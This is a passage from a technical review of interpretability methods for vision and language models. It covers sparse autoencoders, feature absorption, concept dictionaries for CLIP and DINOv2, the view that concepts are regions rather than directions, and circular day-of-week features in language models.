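| Input | Stored number | Output without ReLU | Output with ReLU |
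|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, 0) |

With ReLU, the network recovers both features perfectly unless they are active together. Without ReLU, each feature produces an incorrect negative value for the other, and the network performs better if it stores only one.

Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on the probability p that a feature is active. If the features are independent and equally important, storing both gives an average error of p²/3, while storing one and always guessing the average value of the other gives p/3 − p²/4. Storing both is therefore better when p is below 4/7. When p is 0.1, the errors are 0.003 and 0.031, so storing both gives about one-ninth of the error. When the features are always active (p = 1), the errors are 0.33 and 0.08, so storing one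 is better.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store 20 features in five numbers. When all 20 features were always active, it stored only the five most important. It stored more as the features became rarer. In a network with two dimensions and five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Each direction in a pentagon has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two, so one active feature produces false readings for the other four. ReLU removes the negative readings, and the network learned a negative bias, b, that reduces the positive ones.

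These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but the data were sparse by design. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much the results apply to real networks, and Cammarata argues that the standard examples from image networks have other explanations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a real layer does use superposition, researchers have to work out both the dictionary and the weights from the embeddings alone. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Its encoder computes a weight for every dictionary entry, and its decoder adds up the weighted entries:

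f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), and then x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Here x is the embedding, f holds the weights, the columns of W_d are the dictionary entries, and x̂ is the rebuilt embedding. As in non-negative matrix factorisation, the weights cannot be negative, but the dictionary entries can contain negative numbers, so the method also works on the patch tokens of vision transformers. The encoder computes the weights for a new image without solving an optimisation problem.

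With more entries than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to rebuild each embedding. The original version chooses among them by adding a penalty to the error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The penalty uses the sum of the weights because it changes smoothly and pushes most of them to zero. Penalising the number of active entries would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Penalising the sum also makes all the weights too small. If an embedding consists of one entry of length 1 with a true weight of a, the loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2, in which case the concept is lost.

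TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest weights and set the others to zero, so the remaining weights don't shrink. But a patch of blue sky gets as many concepts as a patch of a crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the n × K largest weights across a batch of n embeddings, so complicated patches can have more than K concepts and simple ones fewer.

Some entries may stop activating during training. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a standard remedy, which trains these dead entries to rebuild the part of the embedding that the active entries missed.

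Matryoshka autoencoders put the entries in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. For example, the first 1,000 entries might form one dictionary, the first 3,000 a second, and all 8,000 a third. Each dictionary has to rebuild the embedding on its own, and the loss is the sum of their errors. Because the smallest dictionary contains only the earliest entries, those entries tend to learn broad concepts, while later ones learn the details.

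### Feature splitting and absorption

A sparse dictionary may not contain the concepts that people would choose. One problem is feature splitting, in which several narrow entries replace a broad one. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on image embeddings. Two of its entries had "tree" as their closest word, but one responded to Christmas trees and the other to trees in fields. Neither entry is wrong, but someone who wanted to remove the concept "tree" would have to find both.

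A second problem, absorption, is harder to notice. Suppose a dictionary has two perpendicular entries, one for ships and one for sails. Rebuilding the embedding of a sailboat takes both, each with a weight of 1, for a total of 2. A single sailboat entry, pointing halfway between them, could rebuild the same embedding with a weight of √2, about 1.41. Because training penalizes the total weight, it may add such an entry. The ship entry then responds to every ship except sailboats, although its strongest examples still make it look like a detector for all ships.

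David Chanin and colleagues named absorption in 2024, after finding it in language models. An entry that seemed to detect words starting with S didn't respond to some of them, such as "short", because a separate entry for that word responded instead. Matryoshka training should reduce the problem. If the ship entry is in the first group and the sailboat entry is not, the first group can't rebuild sailboats well unless the ship entry responds to them.

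Both problems occur because sparsity favours entries for combinations of concepts over entries for the separate concepts. The earlier table of red and blue shapes is an extreme example. The embedding of a red circle, (2,0), needs one entry with a weight of 2 if the dictionary has "red circle", but two entries with a total weight of about 2.83 if it has only "red" and "circle". A sparse autoencoder with room for four entries would therefore learn the four combinations rather than colour and shape separately. Real images have far too many combinations for each to get its own entry, but common ones may well get one.

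### Curve detectors that neurons hid

Gorton provides some of the best evidence that dictionaries can reveal concepts that are hard to find in individual neurons. She trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many entries as the layer had neurons. Cammarata and colleagues had already studied this network's curve detectors in great detail. Each of these neurons responds to curves at a certain angle, but some angles had no matching neuron.

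Gorton showed the network artificial curves at many angles and with different amounts of bend. Some dictionary entries closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to angles between those the known neurons respond to. Artificial curves provide a stronger test than the photographs that most activate an entry, because the experimenter controls the angle and bend.

However, angle varies continuously, so a mixture of two neurons tuned to neighbouring angles may respond most strongly to an angle between them. The new entries show that information about those angles is present, but the network might represent angle as one continuous range rather than as a set of separate concepts.

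The autoencoder also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions into three main entries: a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve was a mistake, and trained two more autoencoders with higher values of λ. In these, the double curve was weaker and the single curves were stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also shows that a setting chosen by the researcher affects which concepts appear. Gorton presents all these findings as examples, not as a systematic test.

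### What a DINOv2 dictionary contains

Fel and colleagues built a much larger dictionary for DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. Like DINOv3, DINOv2 learned from images without human labels. The version they studied turns each image into 261 embeddings of 768 numbers each: 256 patch tokens, one class token and four register tokens. The dictionary has 32,000 entries. On average, eight are active per token, and the embeddings reconstructed from them account for more than 88% of the variance in the originals.

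Fel and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder with BatchTopK for 50 passes over 1.4 million images. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often learn different dictionary entries when retrained, so they required each entry to be a weighted average of real embeddings. To make this practical, they used 128,000 cluster centres in place of the full set of embeddings.

They then measured which dictionary entries matter for classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel) and depth estimation. For each task, they trained a linear probe on DINOv2's embeddings and ranked the entries by their average contribution to the probe's output. The classification probe used the largest share of the dictionary, and the depth probe used the smallest.

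For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important entries was active almost everywhere except on the animal. The entry disappeared when the animal was removed from the picture, so it wasn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues call such entries "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a kind of negation, meaning that the object is in the image but not in this patch. An ordinary heatmap of such an entry would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

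Absorption could also explain these entries. Attention can give every patch the information that the image contains a rabbit. On the rabbit, entries for its ears or fur might already include that information, so a general rabbit entry would be active only elsewhere. The negation would then come from the dictionary rather than from DINOv2. One could test this by checking whether the original embeddings of patches on the rabbit lack the direction that the "Elsewhere" entry represents.

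The results for segmentation are easier to interpret. The 50 most important entries were all active along the edges of objects, such as limbs, ears and the outlines of towers.

Fel and colleagues took the 100 entries most relevant to depth and altered the images to remove some cues and keep others, for example by using a kind of blurring that suppressed shadows. The entries fell into three main groups, which responded to lines of perspective, to shadows and gradual changes in light, and to sudden changes in fine texture, though some entries responded to several cues. People also use these cues to judge depth with one eye, and DINOv2 learned them without any training on depth.

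Hundreds of entries were active only on register tokens. They responded to properties of the whole image, including lighting, motion blur, artistic style and wide-angle lens distortion. Only one entry was exclusive to the class token, and it was active for every image. Researchers who keep only the patch tokens would miss all of these entries.

Three other entries were active across the whole dataset and represented the positions left, right and bottom. They are exceptions to the assumption that each concept is rarely active. Fel and colleagues found that the dictionary's geometry also departed from that assumption, which led them to propose a different view of concepts.

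Because Fel and colleagues added the probes afterwards, the task results don't show that DINOv2 itself uses these entries.

### Dictionaries made of words

Labeling a dictionary of 32,000 unnamed entries takes a lot of work. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) avoided this work in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* by using word embeddings as the dictionary, so every entry already has a name. They could do this because CLIP embeds pictures and text in the same space.

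They took 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases from image captions, and removed near-duplicates. For each image, the method looks for a few non-negative weights w that rebuild the image's embedding z from the word embeddings C. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* writes the problem in its usual form as minimising

‖z − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. This is nearly the same loss as in a sparse autoencoder, but the dictionary is fixed. Bhalla and colleagues recommend using about 10 to 30 concepts per image. They also have to subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the words, because CLIP puts pictures and text in separate parts of the space.

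The method assumes that CLIP's embedding of a combined input is a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and rebuilding the combined embedding from the two separate ones. With ImageNet pictures, the best weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an equal split. The rebuilt embedding had a cosine of 0.76 with the real one, or 0.88 when they combined captions instead. These results support the assumption only roughly, since a cosine of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. Some of the agreement would also occur with any pictures, because CLIP's image embeddings all point in broadly similar directions.

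The word dictionary kept most of CLIP's ability to classify images without further training, but its rebuilt embeddings were not very close to the originals. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the dictionary captures the meaning in the embeddings and loses only other information. This is plausible, but the missing part could also include visual concepts that have no short name. The method was still useful for examining CIFAR100, a dataset of small photographs, where it showed that "woman" and "swimwear" often occurred together.

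Discover-then-Name reverses the order by finding the concepts before naming them. Rao and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP embeddings, then gave each dictionary entry the word with the closest text embedding, chosen from 20,000 common English words. The concepts therefore come from the embeddings, with words used only as labels.

People found the images that activated these entries more consistent than those that activated CLIP's own neurons. But the images were often inconsistent for entries far from every word in the vocabulary, so some of those entries may not represent anything a person would recognise. The names also depend heavily on the vocabulary, so a name can be wrong even when the entry represents a clear concept. When Rao and colleagues removed "bridge" from the vocabulary, two entries for types of bridge were named "prague" and "lisbon" instead.

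### Finding where a concept is

SpLiCE and Discover-then-Name describe the whole image, so a reader who sees "dog" in the list can't tell which part of the picture the concept came from. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on CLIP's patch tokens. It has 8,192 entries, of which an average of 12 are active per patch. Because CLIP's patch tokens are noisy, they first averaged the tokens of patches that a DINO model treats as similar. The German science news service idw (*When AI reveals what it sees*, 2026) suggests such explanations could matter in recognising a malignant mole, for example, because doctors would want to know what the model saw and where.

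CFM also links broad concepts to narrow ones. Entry i is a parent of entry j if i is active in nearly all the patches where j is active. Patches where j is more strongly active count for more. For example, "sailboat" is a child of "ship boat". Comparing entries patch by patch avoids false links between things that merely appear in the same picture, such as cows and fields.

CFM uses these links to improve the names. In a Matryoshka dictionary, a later entry may contain only what distinguishes a sailboat from other ships, and the word closest to that difference could be misleading. CFM therefore adds the parent's vector back before finding the closest word.

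CFM's concepts matched labelled object parts better than those of PatchSAE, an earlier autoencoder for patches. Their average best overlap was 44.3%, compared with 32.2% for PatchSAE. CFM also kept most of CLIP's abilities. A linear classifier on CFM's concepts reached 78.9% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% on ordinary CLIP embeddings and 79.5% with Discover-then-Name. In segmentation, CFM scored an average of 41.3, compared with 41.4 for the same model without concepts.

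The results don't establish one correct number of concepts. When Wittenmayer and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 16,000 entries, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.2% to 78.6%, but each concept's image regions became less consistent, falling from 0.488 to 0.418 on one measure. They chose 8,000 entries as a compromise.

A concept's location in a heatmap can also mislead, because attention mixes information between patches. Ro and colleagues measured this effect by comparing two crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, and only their surroundings and their position in the crop differ. For each entry, they measured how far its activity would have to move to turn one map into the other, divided this distance by the diagonal of the shared area, and averaged the result over the five images that activate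 the entry most. A high score means that the entry's activity moves when the context changes instead of staying with the same content, so its location is weak evidence of what caused it.

In three versions of CLIP, between 15% and 32% of the entries had high scores. These high-scoring entries were most active on a few patches with unusually large embeddings, often in plain background. Vision transformers seem to store information about the whole image in such patches. Register tokens were designed to hold this information instead, which is consistent with Fel and colleagues finding whole-image concepts in DINOv2's registers.

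Removing each group of entries from the embeddings showed how much they differ. These are the results for the smallest version, CLIP-B/16:

| Embeddings | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.8 | 25.9 |
| Without high-scoring entries | 75.5 | 26.0 |
| Without low-scoring entries | 64.9 | 11.7 |

Segmentation depends on the low-scoring, local entries, though the comparison is somewhat uneven because there were more than twice as many local entries to remove as whole-image entries. In the version of CLIP that takes larger images, removing the local entries raised classification accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, so the whole-image entries can be enough to recognise a class.

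Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, tried to connect the two levels. They trained one autoencoder with 8,192 entries on patches and another with 2,048 entries on the whole image. They then learned a table of links B, with few non-zero values and no negative ones, that predicts the image's concepts from those of its patches:

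image concepts ≈ ReLU(B × pooled patch concepts + b).

Finally, they adjusted the patch autoencoder and the links in turn so that they fitted together better.

To test the links, they used pictures with labels for 11 broad categories, such as birds, and for the parts of each. They found the entry that best matched each category and part, then compared the links between these entries with the correct list. The links scored 0.893 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false links. Linking entries that often occur together, roughly as CFM does, scored 0.714. Much of this advantage came from the last stage of training, which raised the share of correct pairs that the links covered from 67.5% to 88.9%.

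That stage changes the patch concepts so that they better predict the image concepts. The method therefore partly creates the final links, and CLIP may not build its image embedding this way. In one experiment, weakening the concept "snake body" in the right part of the picture reduced the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7 percentage points on average. Weakening random concepts had almost no effect, so the link is specific. But the change reached the classifier through the learned table, not through CLIP's own later layers, so this experiment also doesn't show that CLIP builds its embedding this way.

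### Rotating the embedding instead of enlarging it

If superposition is the main reason embeddings are hard to read, a method that can't use more concepts than dimensions should do badly. Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, tested such a method, called CEDAR. It learns a rotation U of CLIP's 768-number embeddings z, keeps the k coordinates that are furthest from zero, and rotates back:

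ẑ = Uᵀ · top_k(U(z − b)) + b,

where b is the average embedding. Training chooses the rotation with the smallest error. A random rotation made AlexNet's neurons harder to interpret, as Bau and colleagues found, but a learned one could do the opposite.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with autoencoders that had 6,144 entries, eight times as many. The table shows how many coordinates or entries each method needed per image to rebuild a given share of the variance:

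| Method | 65% rebuilt | 70% rebuilt | 75% rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| CEDAR | 2.7 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| TopK | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Matryoshka | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| ReLU with penalty | 6.8 | 13.7 | 27.3 |

CEDAR does surprisingly well at 65%, where only it and BatchTopK need fewer entries than TopK, which uses 2.8. Its coordinates can be positive or negative, though, so each can represent two opposite concepts. In a study with 23 participants, people preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to the Matryoshka autoencoder's. Kubaty and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent mixing of concepts comes from looking along the wrong axes, not from a lack of dimensions.

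The trend in their table supports a more limited conclusion, that a rotation may be enough to find the few main concepts in an image, while the finer ones may still require more directions than the space has dimensions. CEDAR needs 1.7 times as many active concepts as BatchTopK at 65% reconstruction, but 2.7 times as many at 75%. A larger dictionary therefore helps more as the reconstruction has to include more detail, and Fel and colleagues reconstructed 88% for DINOv2. However, the larger dictionary may just give common combinations of concepts their own entries.

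### Training the network to be sparse

Another alternative is to make the network's own embeddings sparse, so there is no need to train a dictionary afterwards. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) increased CLIP's final embedding from 768 to 55,296 numbers and applied ReLU to it, then trained the network to match pictures with captions as usual. Only 0.66% of the numbers were active for a typical input, even though the loss had no penalty for using more. In smaller experiments, forcing sparsity with TopK or a penalty made the model less accurate, perhaps because it limited the network too early in training.

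The sparse network was about as accurate as an ordinary one trained on the same data. It averaged 75.6% on six classification tests, compared with 75.1% for the ordinary network, but was slightly worse on ImageNet (77.1% compared with 78.0%). It was also worse at finding the right picture for a caption, with 43.7% correct compared with 45.5%. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because it mainly captures the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider output added 14% more parameters to the image encoder, so they can't say whether the gains came from sparsity or from the larger size.

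The paper measures how clear the concepts are by the average similarity of the images that activate each coordinate. The sparse network scored 0.549, compared with 0.519 and 0.521 for two autoencoders trained on ordinary CLIP models and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. The improvement is modest, and at least one of those autoencoders used a smaller version of CLIP. A clearer advantage is that most of the sparse network's coordinates responded to both pictures and words with the same meaning, while earlier autoencoders trained on CLIP's joint space had mostly found concepts that responded to only one of the two.

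Because the coordinates were readable throughout training, Qin and colleagues could also watch them change. One responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to David Beckham. Another responded at first to red fruit and various creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally detected the dog rose, including its hips. These changes resemble the recursive generalisation that Cammarata describes in neurons.

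Sparse CLIP is an alternative to training a dictionary after the network is trained, but it is still consistent with the idea that a network needs thousands of concepts, since its embedding is 72 times as wide as the original. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about the sparse network don't directly apply to an ordinary CLIP, which may organise its 768 numbers differently.

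## The view that concepts are regions, not directions

Fel and colleagues trained their DINOv2 dictionary on the assumption that concepts are sparse, nearly perpendicular directions. Several measurements of the finished dictionary and the underlying embeddings fitted that assumption poorly. They proposed instead that a concept is a bounded region of the embedding space, and that an embedding's meaning depends on how close it lies to a few typical points.

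### Measurements that fit poorly with sparse directions

If a network stores as many concepts as possible with little interference, their directions should spread out evenly. Fel and colleagues computed a nearly ideal arrangement of 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, in which no two had a cosine above about 0.066. Random vectors reach about 0.2. The dictionary started out random, but training moved it away from the ideal, leaving more strongly aligned pairs than random vectors have. The 100 entries most important to a task such as segmentation were even more aligned.

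This is weaker evidence against sparse directions than it seems. DINOv2's embeddings may vary much more in some directions than in others, and an autoencoder reduces its error by placing more entries in those directions. The training method probably added to this effect, because it built every entry as an average of real embeddings.

Some entries pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. This is also compatible with the view that concepts are directions, because the autoencoder allows no negative weights and so needs two entries to represent both ends of one axis.

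Position is a clearer exception to sparsity, since every patch has a position and the dictionary's three position entries were always active. Fel and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify each patch's position from its embedding. The probes' accuracy was almost perfect up to layer 8, then fell sharply. By the last layers, the probes' 256 vectors lay close to a plane, which suggests the network had reduced position to something like a horizontal and a vertical coordinate.

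The patch tokens of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional set. When Fel and colleagues displayed the three main components as colours, the colours changed gradually and followed the outlines of objects. Patch position could not explain this pattern, because information about position appeared mainly in the third to fifth components, and the pattern remained after they removed that information. If the tokens were built from a dictionary of separate concepts, there would be no particular reason for them to fill the space between those concepts, although some smoothness is unsurprising because neighbouring patches often look alike.

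### Conceptual spaces

The alternative comes from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, whose theory of conceptual spaces describes how people think. Objects are points in a space whose axes are qualities such as weight, colour or temperature, and concepts are regions of that space. His central claim is that natural concepts are convex, meaning that a region containing x and y also contains every point between them:

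tx + (1 − t)y, for every t from 0 to 1.

If two shades are both red, for example, every shade on the line between them should be red too. *The Conceptual VAE* (2022) cites two of his reasons: the way people divide up colours and the relative ease of learning convex regions.

Convexity also follows if people categorise things by the nearest typical example, or prototype. A point x is closer to prototype p than to prototype q when ‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖², which simplifies to

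2x · (q − p) < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

The points closer to one prototype than to another, by Euclidean distance, lie on one side of a flat boundary. With more than two prototypes, each category is the overlap of several such half-spaces, which is always convex.

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether networks have convex regions. They took pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class, chose ten points on the straight line between their embeddings, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The network often assigned these points to the same class as the original pair. They found approximately convex regions in models of images, sound, text, human movement and medical scans. After further training, models also tended to better recognise classes whose regions were more convex in the pretrained model.

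But convexity doesn't distinguish regions from directions. If a concept is a direction, and we count it as present when an embedding's projection onto that direction exceeds a threshold, the embeddings that qualify form a half-space, which is also convex. The difference is that moving further along the direction never leaves the half-space, but would eventually leave a bounded region.

### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

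Fel and colleagues turned this idea into a hypothesis about vision transformers. A layer has a large set of typical points, called archetypes, divided into groups called tiles. One tile might hold kinds of animal and another might hold colours. Each embedding x is a sum over a few active tiles,

x = Σᵢ (zᵢ₁aᵢ₁ + zᵢ₂aᵢ₂ + …),

where aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and so on are the archetypes in tile i. The weights z within each active tile can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each tile contributes a weighted average of its archetypes. All the possible averages in a tile form a convex shape P, such as a line segment for two archetypes or a triangle for three. Adding every point of one shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, written P₁ ⊕ P₂. Under the hypothesis, the layer's whole embedding space is the Minkowski sum of its tiles.

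Suppose one tile represents fur colour, with white at (1,0) and brown at (5,0), and another represents distance, with near at (0,1) and far at (0,3). Each tile is a line segment, and their sum is a rectangle with corners at (1,1), (5,1), (5,3) and (1,3). A patch that is three-quarters brown and halfway between near and far has the embedding

0.25(1,0) + 0.75(5,0) + 0.5(0,1) + 0.5(0,3) = (4,2).

"Mostly brown" is the right half of the rectangle, and fully brown is its right edge. A sparse autoencoder could give "brown" any positive weight, but here the weight can't exceed 1.

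Different sets of tiles can produce the same rectangle. The fur segment is the sum of a segment from (1,0) to (2,0) and another from (0,0) to (3,0), so the same embeddings could come from three tiles. A regular hexagon is the sum of three segments but also of two triangles, so it could represent three factors with two archetypes each or two factors with three archetypes each. Fel and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve it.

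### The argument from attention

The main theoretical support for the hypothesis comes from how attention works. A transformer layer runs several attention computations, called heads, side by side. The argument has three steps:

1. Each head turns every token into a value vector v. For a given patch, it computes positive weights α that add up to 1 and outputs α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …. This is a weighted average, so it lies in the convex shape whose corners are among the value vectors.
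2. A learned matrix W then transforms the output. Because W(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …) = α₁Wv₁ + α₂Wv₂ + …, the corners move but the weights stay the same.
3. The layer adds up the outputs of all its heads, so the total lies in the Minkowski sum of their shapes.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't fully establish the hypothesis. The corners in step 1 are the value vectors of one image, and another image has different ones. The hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes for the whole layer, but the proof doesn't show that different images share them. The layer also adds the attention output to the existing vector and then applies an MLP, which may not preserve these shapes.

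The proof that the outputs fill the whole Minkowski sum also assumes that a head can produce every possible set of weights. A head in the version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied can't do this, because it weights 261 tokens using a query of only 64 numbers. For this network, the proof shows only that the attention outputs lie inside the sum.

### Evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues looked for signs of this structure in DINOv2's last layer. They moved in a straight line from one token to another and measured the distance to the nearest real embeddings. The line soon left the data. They then linked each token to its nearest neighbours and followed the shortest path along these links. The path stayed close to the data throughout.

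This test doesn't favour regions over directions. The second path consists of short steps between real tokens, so it was almost bound to stay close to them. The first result is even slightly unexpected under the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is convex and contains every straight line between its points. The result is still compatible with the hypothesis if each token uses only a few tiles, since the midpoint of two tokens may then combine tiles that rarely occur together. But sparse directions lead to the same expectation. If two embeddings each have eight active concepts and share none, their midpoint has sixteen.

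The second test used archetypal analysis, a method that Adele Cutler and Leo Breiman published in 1994. It describes each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, which must themselves be weighted averages of data points. About ten archetypes per image were enough to match the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. This is surprising because a random point in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never lies between a few others.

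The comparison is uneven, though, because archetypal analysis chose new archetypes for every image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all of them. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so nine principal components would rebuild the tokens at least as well. The result is good evidence that each image's tokens occupy few dimensions, and some evidence that they lie between typical points. It doesn't test the idea of summing several tiles, because archetypal analysis uses only one.

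Finally, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as one might expect if they belonged to tiles. Fel and colleagues call all three results "compatible evidence, not proof", since other geometries could produce the same patterns. They studied one model and don't claim to have refuted the linear representation hypothesis.

### Steering towards a point

The two views imply different results for steering. If brown is a direction, adding more of it should keep making the patch browner. If concepts are regions, the effect should increase only up to the region's edge, and pushing further should produce an embedding unlike any the network normally computes. In the rectangle example, adding (1,0) to the embedding (4,2) gives (5,2), which is on the brown edge and therefore fully brown. Adding (3,0) instead gives (7,2), which is outside the rectangle and further from the brown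 edge than (4,2) is.

Fel and colleagues therefore suggest steering towards an archetype a instead. If p is the tile's current contribution, the new contribution is

(1 − t)p + ta,

and steering stops at t = 1. This could explain why the benefits of steering with sparse autoencoders often level off or reverse at high strengths. It isn't the only explanation, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network, whatever shape its concepts have. A better test would be to estimate the archetype first and check whether the effect peaks there.

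### Circles in language models

The best evidence that some concepts need more than one direction comes from language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be broken down into simpler ones. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because a point's position on one axis leaves at most two possible positions on the other.

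Researchers grouped the entries of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time. In GPT-2, an early language model, the embeddings rebuilt from some groups placed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday, whereas a line from Monday to Sunday would put those two days furthest apart.

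Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe that reads a point in a plane from the model's embedding. When the prompt named day number α, they trained the probe to give the point

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

The researchers then moved the model's embedding to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with one from a prompt about the other day, so the circle carried nearly all the information about the day that these models used. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

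These circles lie in a plane, so they still fit a broader linear hypothesis in which a concept can occupy several dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept this, and they found few other interpretable examples. The circles also don't fit neatly with the view that concepts are convex regions, because the point halfway between Monday and Thursday lies inside the circle, where there is no day. Researchers often call a curve or curved surface like this a concept manifold.

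In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from answering with one day of the week to answering with another. They averaged the model's activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they steered along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order. When they steered in a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any day.

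They also compared distances between activations with distances between the model's outputs, measured along a similar curve of output probabilities. These are the correlations:

| Task | Activations compared along the curve | Activations compared in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Some of the steering result was guaranteed, because a curve from Monday to Thursday that passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday should produce those answers on the way. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this problem with a reverse experiment. They searched for activations that would make the outputs change in their natural order, and found a path that bent along the curve.

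### The geometry that each autoencoder assumes

If concepts have different shapes, the choice of autoencoder affects which ones researchers can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out which shapes common autoencoders can detect. An entry in a standard ReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, where w · x + b > 0, so it can't isolate a concept surrounded by others. TopK entries compete, which suits concepts that differ in angle, but the number active at once is fixed, which is a problem when some concepts need more dimensions than others.

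They designed an autoencoder called SpaDE that measures the distance from an embedding to a set of learned prototypes w:

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²).

The sparsemax function turns these values into non-negative weights that add up to 1 and sets most of the weights for distant prototypes to exactly zero. An entry can then respond to a bounded region, much as in Gärdenfors's account.

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the methods on artificial clusters of points, including an enclosed cluster that no flat boundary could separate from the rest. They scored how well individual entries detected each cluster, with 1 for perfect detection. No entry in the ReLU autoencoder scored above 0.5 on the enclosed cluster, while SpaDE's best entry scored 1. In another test, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variation only when K was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster occupied.

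They designed these clusters to break the older methods' assumptions, so the results show how those methods can fail but not how often they do. The test on DINOv2 is more informative. Across ten classes of photographs, SpaDE's best entries matched the classes more closely than the other methods' best entries did, and for a few classes, such as French horns and gas pumps, the match was perfect. But these classes exclude one another, which favours a method based on the nearest prototype. SpaDE can also split one concept into pieces that are too narrow.

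*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies a related approach to language models. It divides the embedding space into many regions and describes each one by a centre and a few directions along which nearby embeddings vary. The method still uses directions, but each one has meaning only within its region.

### Covering a curve with small directions

Supporters of sparse dictionaries can reply that many directions, each covering a small stretch, can represent a curve well. On a circle of radius 1, with evenly spaced dictionary entries of length 1, two neighbouring entries separated by an angle θ can exactly rebuild the point halfway between them with a total weight of 1/cos(θ/2). That weight is 1.41 with four entries, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24, so adding entries reduces the sparsity penalty, but by less and less. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder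 scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 entries on such a circle and found that the entries divided it up in this way, which they call tiling. The curve detectors that Gorton had found in InceptionV1, each tuned to a different angle, may be another example.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a real language model. They describe an embedding as a sum of points from a few manifolds, which gives the usual linear hypothesis if every manifold is a straight ray. An autoencoder could represent a manifold compactly, using the same small group of entries together at every point, or it could tile the manifold, using different entries for different stretches.

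They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took many more entries than it had dimensions, and many of them overlapped. In the manifold for years, some entries were active once every ten years and represented the last digit, while others represented the decade. The autoencoders preserved the shape of the manifold, but you can't see it by looking at a single entry. This also suggests why steering with a single entry often works badly, since pushing the activation in a straight line soon moves it off the curve.

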